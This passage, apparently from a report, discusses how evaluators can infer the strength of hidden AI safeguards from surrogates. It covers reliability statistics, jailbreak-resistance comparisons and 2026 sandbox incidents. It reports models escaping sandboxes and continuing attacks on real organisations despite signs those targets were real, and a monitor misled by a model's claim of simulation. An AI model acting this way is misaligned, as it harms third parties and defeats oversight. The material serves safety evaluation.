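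*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier uses of the method. In a simple version, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a program's failure probability is at most 0.0001 and has no view about the other 10 per cent. The assessor wants to know the *expected* failure probability, which is the chance that the program fails on its next demand. Before any tests, the worst case is that the other 10 per cent belongs to a program that always fails, so the expected value could be as high as 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1.

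A single pass rules out a program that always fails. After 1,000 passes, the worst place for the remaining 10 per cent is a failure probability of about 0.0011, which is low enough for the program to have a fair chance of passing every test but high enough to raise the expected value, now at most about 0.00014. This worst prior is better understood as the most pessimistic reading of the little that the assessor has said than as the assessor's real belief, because a prior that described real belief should not change with the evidence.

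*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to records that include failures. It derives a general solution for the lowest probability that a program will handle a given number of future demands without failing. The solution concerns one system, so an evaluator could apply it to the surrogate's record but would still need to argue that the result applies to the target.

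In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor wants 99 per cent confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor uses a uniform prior, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without failing. The requirement rises to 46,861 demands if the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads belief within those ranges, and an assessor may have no evidence for that spread.

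After one failure, the totals become 9,229 and 52,320. But if the assessor had stated beliefs about only two ranges, one failure would reduce the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes followed. To avoid this, the assessor would need evidence that the program is very reliable but not perfect.

All these calculations also assume that test results are independent. An evaluator might produce 1,000 test requests by rewording ten originals, and a filter that blocks an original will probably block most of its variants. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor state how likely successes and failures are to cluster. They find that any doubt about independence can eventually make further passes reduce the worst-case confidence. A reliable program would produce a very long run of passes, but so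 would a mediocre one if the tests were all easy in the same way, or if the people checking the results kept missing failures.

The decline does not happen if the program may be free of faults, but confidence still has a limit. For an assessor who is 70 per cent sure that a program has no faults and sees a 10 per cent chance that the results cluster, their formula gives a limit of about 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. The evaluator of a surrogate could therefore face two limits, one from doubt about the tests and one from doubt about the match.

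### When the new system is probably no worse

An evaluator who cannot show that two safeguards match may still have reason to think the target is at least as good as the surrogate. For example, the target may be a newer version of the surrogate with some faults corrected. Littlewood and colleagues call this a claim that the new system is *not worse than the existing system*. They note that French railway law similarly requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before.

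Their method needs the following inputs:

- the assessor's confidence *c* that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's;
- a limit *L* on the old system's failure probability, and the assessor's doubt *d* that the old system meets it;
- the number of tests that the new system has passed, with no failures.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. So *L* is 0.001, *d* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.9. The two beliefs could be wrong in different circumstances, so the assessor can rely on both being right only with probability *c − d*, or 0.89. In that case the new system also fails on at most one demand in 1,000. Otherwise it might always fail. Before any tests of the new system, the worst expected failure probability is therefore:

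*0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111*

Tests of the new system quickly improve on this. The last column below adds a belief that the old system has a 50 per cent chance of having no faults.

| Tests passed by the new system | Worst case, *c* = 0.9 | Worst case, *c* = 1 | Worst case, *c* = 0.9, old system possibly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0047 |
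| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

For a safeguard that nobody outside the company can query, only the top row applies. Even if the surrogate is almost certainly excellent, a 10 per cent doubt about whether the target is as good gives an expected failure rate of 11 per cent. Ten passed tests of the target reduce this to about 0.5 per cent because they practically rule out a target that does nothing. An evaluator with no access should therefore try hard to arrange at least a few tests of the target, perhaps by asking the developer to run them under supervision.

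After testing, the result depends little on *c*. If the assessor were only 50 per cent confident that the new system was no worse, 1,000 passes would still bring the worst case down to about 0.0013. This helps because Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has put a number on such a belief. For a corrected program, they suggest that 0.5 could be a cautious value, since attempts to fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse.

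If the assessor does not allow for the possibility of perfection, no number of tests brings the worst-case expected failure probability below 0.001. Under a uniform prior, 10,000 passes would give an expected failure probability of about 0.0001. This limit exists because the assessor has not stated how likely the old system is to be much better than 0.001, so in the worst case both the old and new systems have a failure probability of exactly 0.001.

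In the last column, the assessor has stated more beliefs. If there is a 0.5 chance that the old system is perfect and a 0.9 chance that the new one is no worse, there must be at least a 0.4 chance that both are perfect. Each passed test makes it more likely that both are perfect, so the worst-case figure keeps falling.

This way of getting past the floor suits simple protection software better than AI safeguards. Salako and Zhao say that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The public filter is not perfect either, since it has already let 30 dangerous requests through. Littlewood and colleagues show that a full distribution for the old system also lowers the floor, but the evaluator would need much more evidence about the surrogate to justify that distribution.

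### Why the surrogate's distribution is a poor prior for the target

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using beliefs about the surrogate as the prior for the target can be optimistic once test results come in. This holds even when the evaluator is certain that the target is no worse than the surrogate, which makes the prior seem cautious.

Suppose, for example, that the surrogate's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.1. If the evaluator uses the same beliefs for the target and it passes 100 tests, the 0.1 possibility becomes negligible, because a system that fails on a tenth of demands would almost never pass them all. The expected failure probability falls to about 0.0001.

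Now suppose the target is as good as the surrogate if the surrogate is good, and ten times better if the surrogate is bad. Its failure probability is then either 0.0001 or 0.01, so it is certainly no worse than the surrogate. But the improvement also makes the target's weakness harder to detect, because a system that fails on 1 per cent of demands passes 100 tests more than a third of the time. After the same 100 passes, the expected failure probability is about 0.0028, roughly 27 times what the supposedly cautious calculation gave.

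The effect also appears in Littlewood and colleagues' figures. In one case, the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, whose expected failure probability is about 0.001. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, its worst-case expected failure probability is about 0.000026. Using the old system's distribution as the prior would have given about 0.000009, roughly a third of the worst-case figure.

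### When more surrogate evidence makes the result worse

A low expected failure probability does not guarantee high confidence that a system meets a particular limit. In the example where *c* is 0.9, the assessor has only 0.89 confidence that the new system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The remaining 0.11 probability could fall on a failure rate slightly above that limit. Tests can hardly distinguish such a rate from one at the limit, so worst-case confidence in the limit remains at 0.89 however many tests the system passes.

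Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, deal with claims of this kind. They also ask the assessor how likely each system is to have met an engineering goal much stricter than the limit. If a system either meets the goal or misses the limit, tests can distinguish the two possibilities. They also take into account failure-free operation of both systems. The two systems may be a single product in two environments, as in their example of an autonomous vehicle that moves from city A to city B.

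The company wants 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in city B, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. It is already 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets a goal 100 times stricter in each city, and 95 per cent confident that the vehicle is at least as safe in B as in city A. Without evidence from A, the vehicle would have to drive 75.5 million fatality-free miles in B. With that evidence, the formula gives the following requirements.

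| Fatality-free miles in city A | Fatality-free miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The middle row shows the benefit an evaluator would hope for from a surrogate. In the other two, a good record in city A leads to a higher requirement in B than ignoring A would, which looks absurd. Both results come from the 5 per cent chance that the vehicle is *less* safe in B. The company has not said how the vehicle's safety in the two cities would be related in that case.

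In the worst case, the vehicle might be extremely safe in A but narrowly fail to meet the limit in B. Ten billion good miles in A make this combination more credible, including the failure in B. The vehicle might also be extremely unsafe in A but excellent in B. The first good miles in A rule out that possibility, which removes some of the company's confidence in B.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such beliefs, and agree that experience would not normally support them, but nothing the company has said rules them out. When a worst case looks absurd, they advise the assessor to check whether the evidence supports a further belief that would exclude it, or whether the stated beliefs contain a mistake. They also allow that the absurd case may be an extreme version of something plausible. They say an assessor must not simply choose the form of belief that gives the most favourable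 result, which they call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

For a hidden filter, the missing belief would be about how much worse the target might be than the surrogate. An evaluator might learn from the developer's records that versions of the filter rarely differ by more than a few percentage points, and could then rule out the most extreme cases. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) studies a different added belief, the assessor having some prior confidence that the system is free of faults.

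### Families of similar products

Sometimes the evaluator has several surrogates, such as earlier products from the same supplier, and no reason to think any of them matches the target. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian model that combines disparate evidence for the quantitative assessment*, treat such products as members of a family. Each product has its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution shared by the family. The assessor does not know this distribution but learns about it from each product's record.

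Products are "similar" in this model if the assessor, before seeing any of them in use, would have no preference when guessing which will prove most reliable. They may still differ widely in reliability. Similarity is a much weaker condition than equivalence, and it supports weaker conclusions.

In the numerical example, three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without a failure, and the assessor wants to know whether a fourth will do the same. Littlewood and Wright tried a range of priors for the family. Under one of the vaguest, the probability was 0.06 before any evidence and 0.75 given the three earlier records. It was 0.96 given a flawless record of 10 million demands for the fourth product alone, and 0.99 given both kinds of evidence.

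The 0.75 figure hardly changed across the eight priors of this broad type. Littlewood and Wright conjecture that with *m* flawless predecessors the probability approaches *m/(m + 1)* as the records get longer. If so, an assessor would need 19 flawless predecessors to reach 0.95. Longer records for the same three products would show more precisely how good those three were, but would add little about how much products in the family vary. Littlewood and Wright observe that, in practice, assessors are more likely to have a lot of data on a few products than data on many.

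At the other extreme, the assessor may already know how the family varies. In one such case, the probability that the fourth product would handle the 10 million demands was 0.87 both before and after the assessor learned about the other three. The assessor already knew everything their records could show about the family, and the records contained no information specific to the fourth product.

Littlewood and Wright consider the benefit of evidence from similar products modest but worth having, since the evidence costs little. In their first example, the fourth product had a flawless record of its own, and adding the records of the other three cut its estimated chance of failure in the next 10 million demands from 0.04 to 0.01. Evidence from similar products was most useful as a supplement to direct evidence.

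Littlewood and colleagues object that family models require the assessor to specify beliefs about every way the family might vary, which is even harder than describing one system.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) apply conservative inference to this kind of evidence in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*. They ask how likely a new system is to be perfect when several earlier systems from the same development process have run extensively without failure.

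That probability is useful partly because it simplifies the assessment of a safeguard with a backup. The pair fails only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is an independent 5 per cent chance that the backup has any fault, the pair fails on at most one demand in 20,000. Unlike the beta-factor model, this calculation does not require an estimate of how often the two channels fail together. But it works only for a backup simple enough to be perfect.

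### When the surrogate and the target receive different inputs

Even if two filters are identical, their overall success rates will differ when they receive different requests. Suppose the public filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests in English and 80 per cent of those in other languages. On the public service, 90 per cent of dangerous requests are in English, so the filter blocks:

*0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%*

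If the restricted product's customers send half their dangerous requests in other languages, the same filter blocks:

*0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.5%*

An evaluator who expected 97.1 per cent would underestimate the share of requests that get through by a factor of more than three. The correction is called reweighting. The evaluator measures the success rate for each type of input on the surrogate, then averages those rates using the target's mix of inputs:

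*success rate on the target = sum over all types of (share of that type on the target × success rate for that type)*

This sum is a simple case of what Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call a transport formula, a rule for carrying a result from one population to another. It is valid only if the success rate for each type is the same in both populations. "Other languages" may be too broad a type to meet that condition. If two-thirds of the requests in that group were in French and the rest in Welsh, the filter could block 95 per cent of the French requests and only 50 per cent of the Welsh ones and still average 80 per cent. If the restricted product's requests in other languages were mainly in Welsh, the filter's success rate for that group would be closer to 50 per cent, and the figure of 89.5 would be too high.

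The evaluator also needs enough tests of each type. A sample of 1,000 requests with the public service's mix contains only about 100 in other languages. If the filter blocks 80 of those, its true rate for them could plausibly be from 71 to 87 per cent. That uncertainty has little effect on the overall figure for the public service, but it moves the figure for the restricted product by about four percentage points in either direction. If the public service does not accept a type of input, such as uploaded images, testing it gives the evaluator no rate to reweight for that type.

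When the evaluator does not know the target's mix of demands, a deliberately difficult test can still give a minimum success rate. Salako and colleagues describe tests that contain a larger share of the demands a system handles badly than it will meet in use. If the success rate for each type of demand stays the same, the system must do at least as well in use as in the tests. For example, if a filter works better in English than in other languages and blocks 89.5 per cent of an even mix of the two, it will block at least that share wherever English makes up half or more of the dangerous requests.

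That reasoning holds only if the evaluator knows which inputs are difficult and the target's users send no more of them than the evaluator did. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mathematics for a system that is no worse than its predecessor also applies to an environment that is no more demanding than the last one. They give Ariane 5 as a case in which people wrongly believed the new environment was no more demanding.

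A safeguard against deliberate misuse may have no stable mix of requests to measure, because attackers choose what to send. If an attacker knows that the filter is weaker in languages other than English, every request will be in one of them, and the filter will block 80 per cent. If the attacker discovers the weakness in Welsh and switches to it, the filter will block only 50 per cent. The evaluator should therefore report the lowest blocking rate for any type of request that an attacker could use on the target, along with the average for ordinary traffic.

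## How well do results carry over from one AI safeguard to another?

An evaluator who wants to reweight a filter's results for a new mix of requests needs the filter's own success rate for each type of request. Published tests of AI services rarely report this rate. They usually measure how often the whole service refuses, which combines the filter's blocks with the model's refusals.

### The guard's share of the refusals

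Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two contributions. They studied *guards*, which are separate classifiers that block or pass the inputs or outputs of an AI model. The public filter in the running example is a guard. When a guard in their main experiment judged a request unsafe, it returned a fixed refusal message, and the model never received the request. Each refusal therefore came either from the guard or from the model. Zhang and colleagues counted the guard's blocks by searching the stored responses for the exact message, and used a language model to find refusals among the rest. They then calculated:

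*guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals)*

The tests put a text-only guard called WildGuard in front of two openly available models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests. The ranges in the table cover both models and two ways of disguising a request.

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
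|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can occur only in a test, because a guard in real use receives what the attacker sends. Test software may instead give the guard the plain request from the benchmark, which makes the guard look far better than it is. Attacks succeeded on 25 to 48 per cent of requests when the guard received the disguised version, but on only 1 per cent when it received the plain one. A typical results table would use the same words for both tests.

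The same mistake had inflated the results of another defence. When Zhang and colleagues gave that defence only what an attacker would supply, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3. They also read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. Some of these made the mistake easy to make, but Zhang and colleagues found no other published figure that it had distorted.

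Zhang and colleagues devised the analysis after collecting the data, which would normally be a reason for doubt. But they then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new sets of tests, and a separate repeat of the experiment gave almost the same counts. The exact shares are unlikely to hold elsewhere, since they come from one guard and two fairly small models, but the important result for surrogate evidence is that the share is unstable.

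### Reusing a guard in front of another model

When a developer moves a guard to a different model, the old product's overall refusal rate can mislead, as in the invented case of a restricted product whose model refuses nothing. It also misled in the image tests, where InternVL3-8B with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 harmful requests sent as images, though the guard blocked none of them. A guard that could read images raised the total to 100 and made 99 of the refusals itself. The two guards would look nearly equal to anyone who saw only the totals.

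Pixtral-12B is much more likely to answer such requests. Attacks that used images succeeded 60 per cent of the time without a guard, and 59 and 61 per cent of the time with the two text-only guards. With the guard that could read images, they succeeded 2 per cent of the time. A developer who attributed InternVL3-8B's 91 refusals to the text-only guard, and then used that guard with Pixtral-12B, would have gained no protection against these attacks.

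The guard's own behaviour carried over much better. In front of both models, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests with one disguise and 30 with the other, as expected of a program that acts before the model does. Its effect on successful attacks was less stable. With the first disguise, it reduced them from 57 to 48 per cent on InternVL3-8B and from 60 to 44 per cent on Pixtral-12B, although it blocked 28 requests each time. A block prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have answered, and InternVL3-8B would probably have refused more of the blocked requests anyway. With 100 requests per test, some of the difference between the 9-point and 16-point reductions may also be due to chance.

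To predict how a reused guard will perform, an evaluator therefore needs the guard's own blocking rate on the new product's inputs and the rate at which the new model answers dangerous requests that the guard lets through. For any product it has already tested, the developer can separate the guard's blocks from the model's refusals without further testing, because it knows what message its guard returns. This is harder for outsiders, though Zhang and colleagues cite researchers who did it with high accuracy.

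The evaluator should also ask how many harmless requests the service refuses, because a safeguard that refuses nearly everything will look equally strong whichever model it protects. The defence with the best safety score in one set of tests refused between 74 and 100 per cent of comparable harmless requests on Google's Gemini models.

### How much effort different safeguards withstand

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading AI developers' safeguards by looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had found one for every system it had tested. It therefore compares safeguards by how long an expert needs to find one.

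In one comparison, researchers attacked two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. Breaking the first system's safeguards took about 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. An evaluator who used the first system as a surrogate for the second would have underestimated the effort by a factor of about 40.

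Safeguards also differ widely in strength among products of the same date, so release date alone is not a good guide to how strong a safeguard is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) compared the latest models from different developers and found that some took around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours. He called time "a pretty rough metric", and it does depend on who is attacking and what they already know, but a tenfold difference is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

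Capability is no better as a guide. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its systems it chooses to give the strongest ones. The second reason matters for the restricted product in the running example, because a developer able to build a strong filter may have decided not to use it there.

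Protection can vary just as much within one product. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some safeguards cover only one category of misuse, so evaluators can't infer from a strong result for biology how well the same model is protected against fraud, for example.

### Four flagship models under the same attacks

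Unlike UK AISI in these comparisons, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) names the systems it tests, and it uses the same attacks on every model. The researchers, who worked for the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a stock of known techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The 360 harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyber-attacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these areas.

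The cost in the table estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal attack by random search. The lower limit for the two strongest models comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model (developer) | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 designed ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
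| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Timm and colleagues tested three recent releases, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, in the same week of July 2026. Two withstood every attack, while more than three-quarters of the designed attacks worked universally on the third. A test of any one of these models would not have been a reliable guide to the strength of another developer's safeguards.

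Earlier versions from the same developer predicted the results better, but not in detail. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal attacks, and neither did their successors. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 were both weak overall. In biology, however, the number of designed attacks that worked universally fell from 10 for Grok 4.3 to zero for Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. An evaluator relying on Grok 4.3 would have reported a weakness in biology that the developer had fixed.

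Nor do the zeros for the two strongest models mean that no universal attack exists. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true proportion that would work could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. The scoring was also cautious. In a check against human judgements, the automatic scorer missed 23.6 per cent of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failures. If those rates applied evenly, an attack that really worked on 90 per cent of requests would score:

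*0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023 ≈ 0.69*

That is below the 75 per cent threshold, so the attack would not count as universal.

Two competent tests of the same product can reach opposite results, as happened with GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal attack on it, but UK AISI found one in six hours, as The Decoder reports, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Timm and colleagues had left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which may explain the difference. OpenAI also updated the safeguards after UK AISI's finding, so the two teams may have tested different versions. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Its result for the earlier version is therefore surrogate evidence about the one OpenAI released.

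A test that takes little effort can sometimes stand in for a more demanding one on the same model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, random attacks nearly always did best in the same areas as designed attacks. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. An evaluator with little time could therefore use random attacks to find a weak model's worst areas. For the two strong models, however, random attacks found too little to show where a skilled attacker should look.

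### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two filters may block the same share of dangerous requests but miss different ones. Researchers have studied this kind of overlap more in language models that answer questions than in filters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce 33 per cent if a question had three equally tempting wrong options. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

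The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not show how often a hidden filter fails or on which requests, which is what an evaluator wants to know. Two safeguards' errors can be too correlated for one to back up the other well, but not correlated enough for one to stand in for the other. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and 50 of those misses are the same. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 10, so the second filter is a poor backup for the first. It is also a poor surrogate, because a complete list of its misses would include only half of the first filter's.

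It also matters why two safeguards make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to two text-only guards, first as text and then as images. The first guard blocked all 100 text requests and the second blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the images. Both guards also passed 200 harmless requests sent as images, so they were treating every image alike. Neither guard can accept images, and the test software removed them before the guards made a decision. An evaluator who knew that the second guard also could not accept images could have predicted its failure from the first guard's with near certainty, but no similar fact about its inputs would have predicted that it would block 81 of the text requests.

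The attacks in Timm and colleagues' tests fall between these two cases. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 and in every area, while others raised it for one model or area but barely changed it, or even lowered it, for another. So even when an attack works on the public filter, evaluators have to try it on the restricted one to learn its success rate there.

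### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers often switch safeguards off during testing to measure what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, gives some outside evaluators models with reduced protection against misuse for cyber-attacks. The safeguards removed vary from test to test. In cyber tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well.

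Testing a model without its classifiers gives direct evidence about the model but none about the classifiers. If the classifiers only block things, a model that cannot do a harmful task without them should not be able to do it with them, so a developer can apply a finding of inability to the protected product. If the unprotected model succeeds, the test shows only that the classifiers would need to block the task.

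When a company supplies similar models with different levels of protection, some results carry over between them and others do not. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that check inputs and outputs for prohibited cyber activity, whereas Claude Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards. If both products use the same trained model, a test of what Mythos 5 can do is good evidence of what Fable 5's classifiers have to contain. But the clean result that Timm and colleagues obtained for Fable 5 does not carry over to Mythos 5 for cyber activity, because Mythos 5 lacks the safeguards that may have produced it. For biological weapons, the evaluator would first have to find out which safeguards the two products share.

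Evaluators can connect the two versions by running records from an unprotected test through the safeguards afterwards. Anthropic did this with three incidents, described below, in which unprotected models had broken into real organisations' systems. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. The classifiers from a mode of its Claude Code product that lets the model act with little supervision would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event also caught two, but missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

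That last result is a reason for caution about using another safeguard's results to judge the internal monitor in the running example. The filter and the after-the-event monitors came from the same company and processed the same incidents, yet the filter stopped one that the monitors missed. Three incidents are too few to show how often this would happen, and the developer ran the test itself. A replay also stops at the first block, so it can't show whether the model would have given up or looked for another way in.

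### What one laboratory's accidents showed about the others

A sandbox, a sealed environment for risky tests, is also a safeguard that outsiders can rarely inspect. Several sandboxes failed in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic's staff began searching their own records.

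A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside supplier of cyber evaluations. The instructions told the models to find a piece of text hidden in a fictional company's network and said they had no internet access. In fact the connection was open, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its partner.

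The first search missed a group of records. In August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for the evaluation organisation METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Anthropic says that the same partner built all four tests and that a misconfiguration left internet access open in each.

UK AISI reports that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The model was Claude Mythos 5, which the testers had deliberately given internet access.

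| Tests | Who supplied the environment | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, disclosed in July | Not Irregular's open connection, but an isolated environment | It exploited an unknown flaw |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Irregular | Someone had left the connection open by mistake |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | The same partner | The same kind of mistake |
| UK AISI's, disclosed in August | UK AISI | The testers had allowed it |

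Only Anthropic's four incidents can be shown to share a supplier and a type of misconfiguration. OpenAI's disclosure still helped Anthropic by prompting a search, but the search found a different fault. Someone who had treated OpenAI's sandbox as a surrogate for Anthropic's would have looked for a sophisticated escape and might have overlooked an open connection.

Irregular also worked for other laboratories. The contents list of OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 names it as an outside cyber evaluator, alongside UK AISI and its American counterpart. After Anthropic's disclosure, it was therefore reasonable to ask OpenAI whether its tests had the same fault, but not to assume that they did. Other clients were probably exposed if the fault lay in a standard environment that Irregular supplied to everyone, but they may not have been if it arose from a misunderstanding specific to Anthropic's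 arrangements. Similarly, if Google or Meta disclosed that a model had reached an outside organisation, this would point to a common cause only if the disclosure identified the supplier or the fault.

Some invented probabilities show how much the first disclosure could justify. Suppose a laboratory ran 10,000 similar tests, and an evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that they had an open connection. On learning that the laboratory used the same supplier as Anthropic, the evaluator raises this to 50 per cent. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 10,000 runs with an open connection would have a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one incident. The probability that this laboratory had an incident therefore rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, which is ample reason to search its records but not to accuse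 it. The rate is uncertain because the 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic thought access was possible, and far fewer may have had an open connection.

The argument also depends on what caused the harm. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It later withdrew that account. The models had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real, and when researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs of reality, the model mostly carried on. If the open connection explains the incidents, they are mainly evidence about other tests from the same supplier. To the extent that the model's behaviour explains them, they are evidence about the same model in other environments. UK AISI's incident supports the explanation based on the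 model's behaviour, since it involved the same model and no misconfiguration.

A single run was a poor surrogate even for other runs of the same model. One of the four models, an internal research version, had stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. But when its researchers later restarted the model from points in the record of that run, it continued the attack in most reruns.

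Results from one set of sandboxes did not carry over to another within Anthropic either. Anthropic reports that in a review of recent internal tests, no model had broken out of the company's own sandboxes to reach outside systems, although some had used configuration errors. The company had been watching its internal use of AI agents fairly closely but had neglected evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Brundage and colleagues' term "portfolio blindness" applies here to the tests themselves.

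Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews, but outsiders see only what a laboratory chooses to publish. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have come to light without Anthropic's search. A laboratory that says nothing may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or never searched.

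A published clean search is much stronger evidence that no incident occurred than silence is. Suppose the laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of having had an incident, and that a search finds three incidents in four, as Anthropic's first search did. If the laboratory publishes a clean search, the chance falls to about 2.7 per cent. If it says nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.3 per cent, assuming that half of laboratories search, half of those that find an incident disclose it, and those with nothing to disclose stay silent. Selective searching and disclosure also distort comparisons between companies, since one that searches 481 million records and publishes four incidents will look worse than one that never searched. METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents should be less exposed to this problem, because its agreement covers records from outside the period in which they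 occurred and lets employees share confidential information.

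## How can an evaluator check that the tested item matches the hidden one?

To check that the restricted product runs the same program as the public filter, an evaluator needs evidence from the restricted product itself or from someone with access to it, because tests of the public filter cannot show this. The table lists four ways to get that evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can show | What the evaluator must trust |
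|---|---|---|
| Documents and change records | What the developer believes each product runs | The records are complete and correct |
| Cryptographic hashes | Two files are identical | Whoever calculated the hashes, and that the products run those files |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular machine has loaded a particular program | The chip's manufacturer, and that customers' requests go to that machine |
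| Tests of the hidden item in a secure facility | How that item behaves there | The item is the one in use, and it behaves the same way outside |

Evaluators often need several of these at once. For example, a test in a secure room provides little evidence about the restricted product unless a hash matches the filter tested there to the one that customers use.

### Documents and change records

Good records would show which version of the filter each product ran on each date, with what settings, and who approved every change. An evaluator can compare these records with documents that staff produced for other purposes, such as fault reports and customer complaint logs. A developer who wanted to mislead the evaluator would have to alter all of them consistently.

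Honest records can still miss a problem. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X. That year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A list of approved releases might not have shown either the changes to Grok's instructions or the faults at Anthropic.

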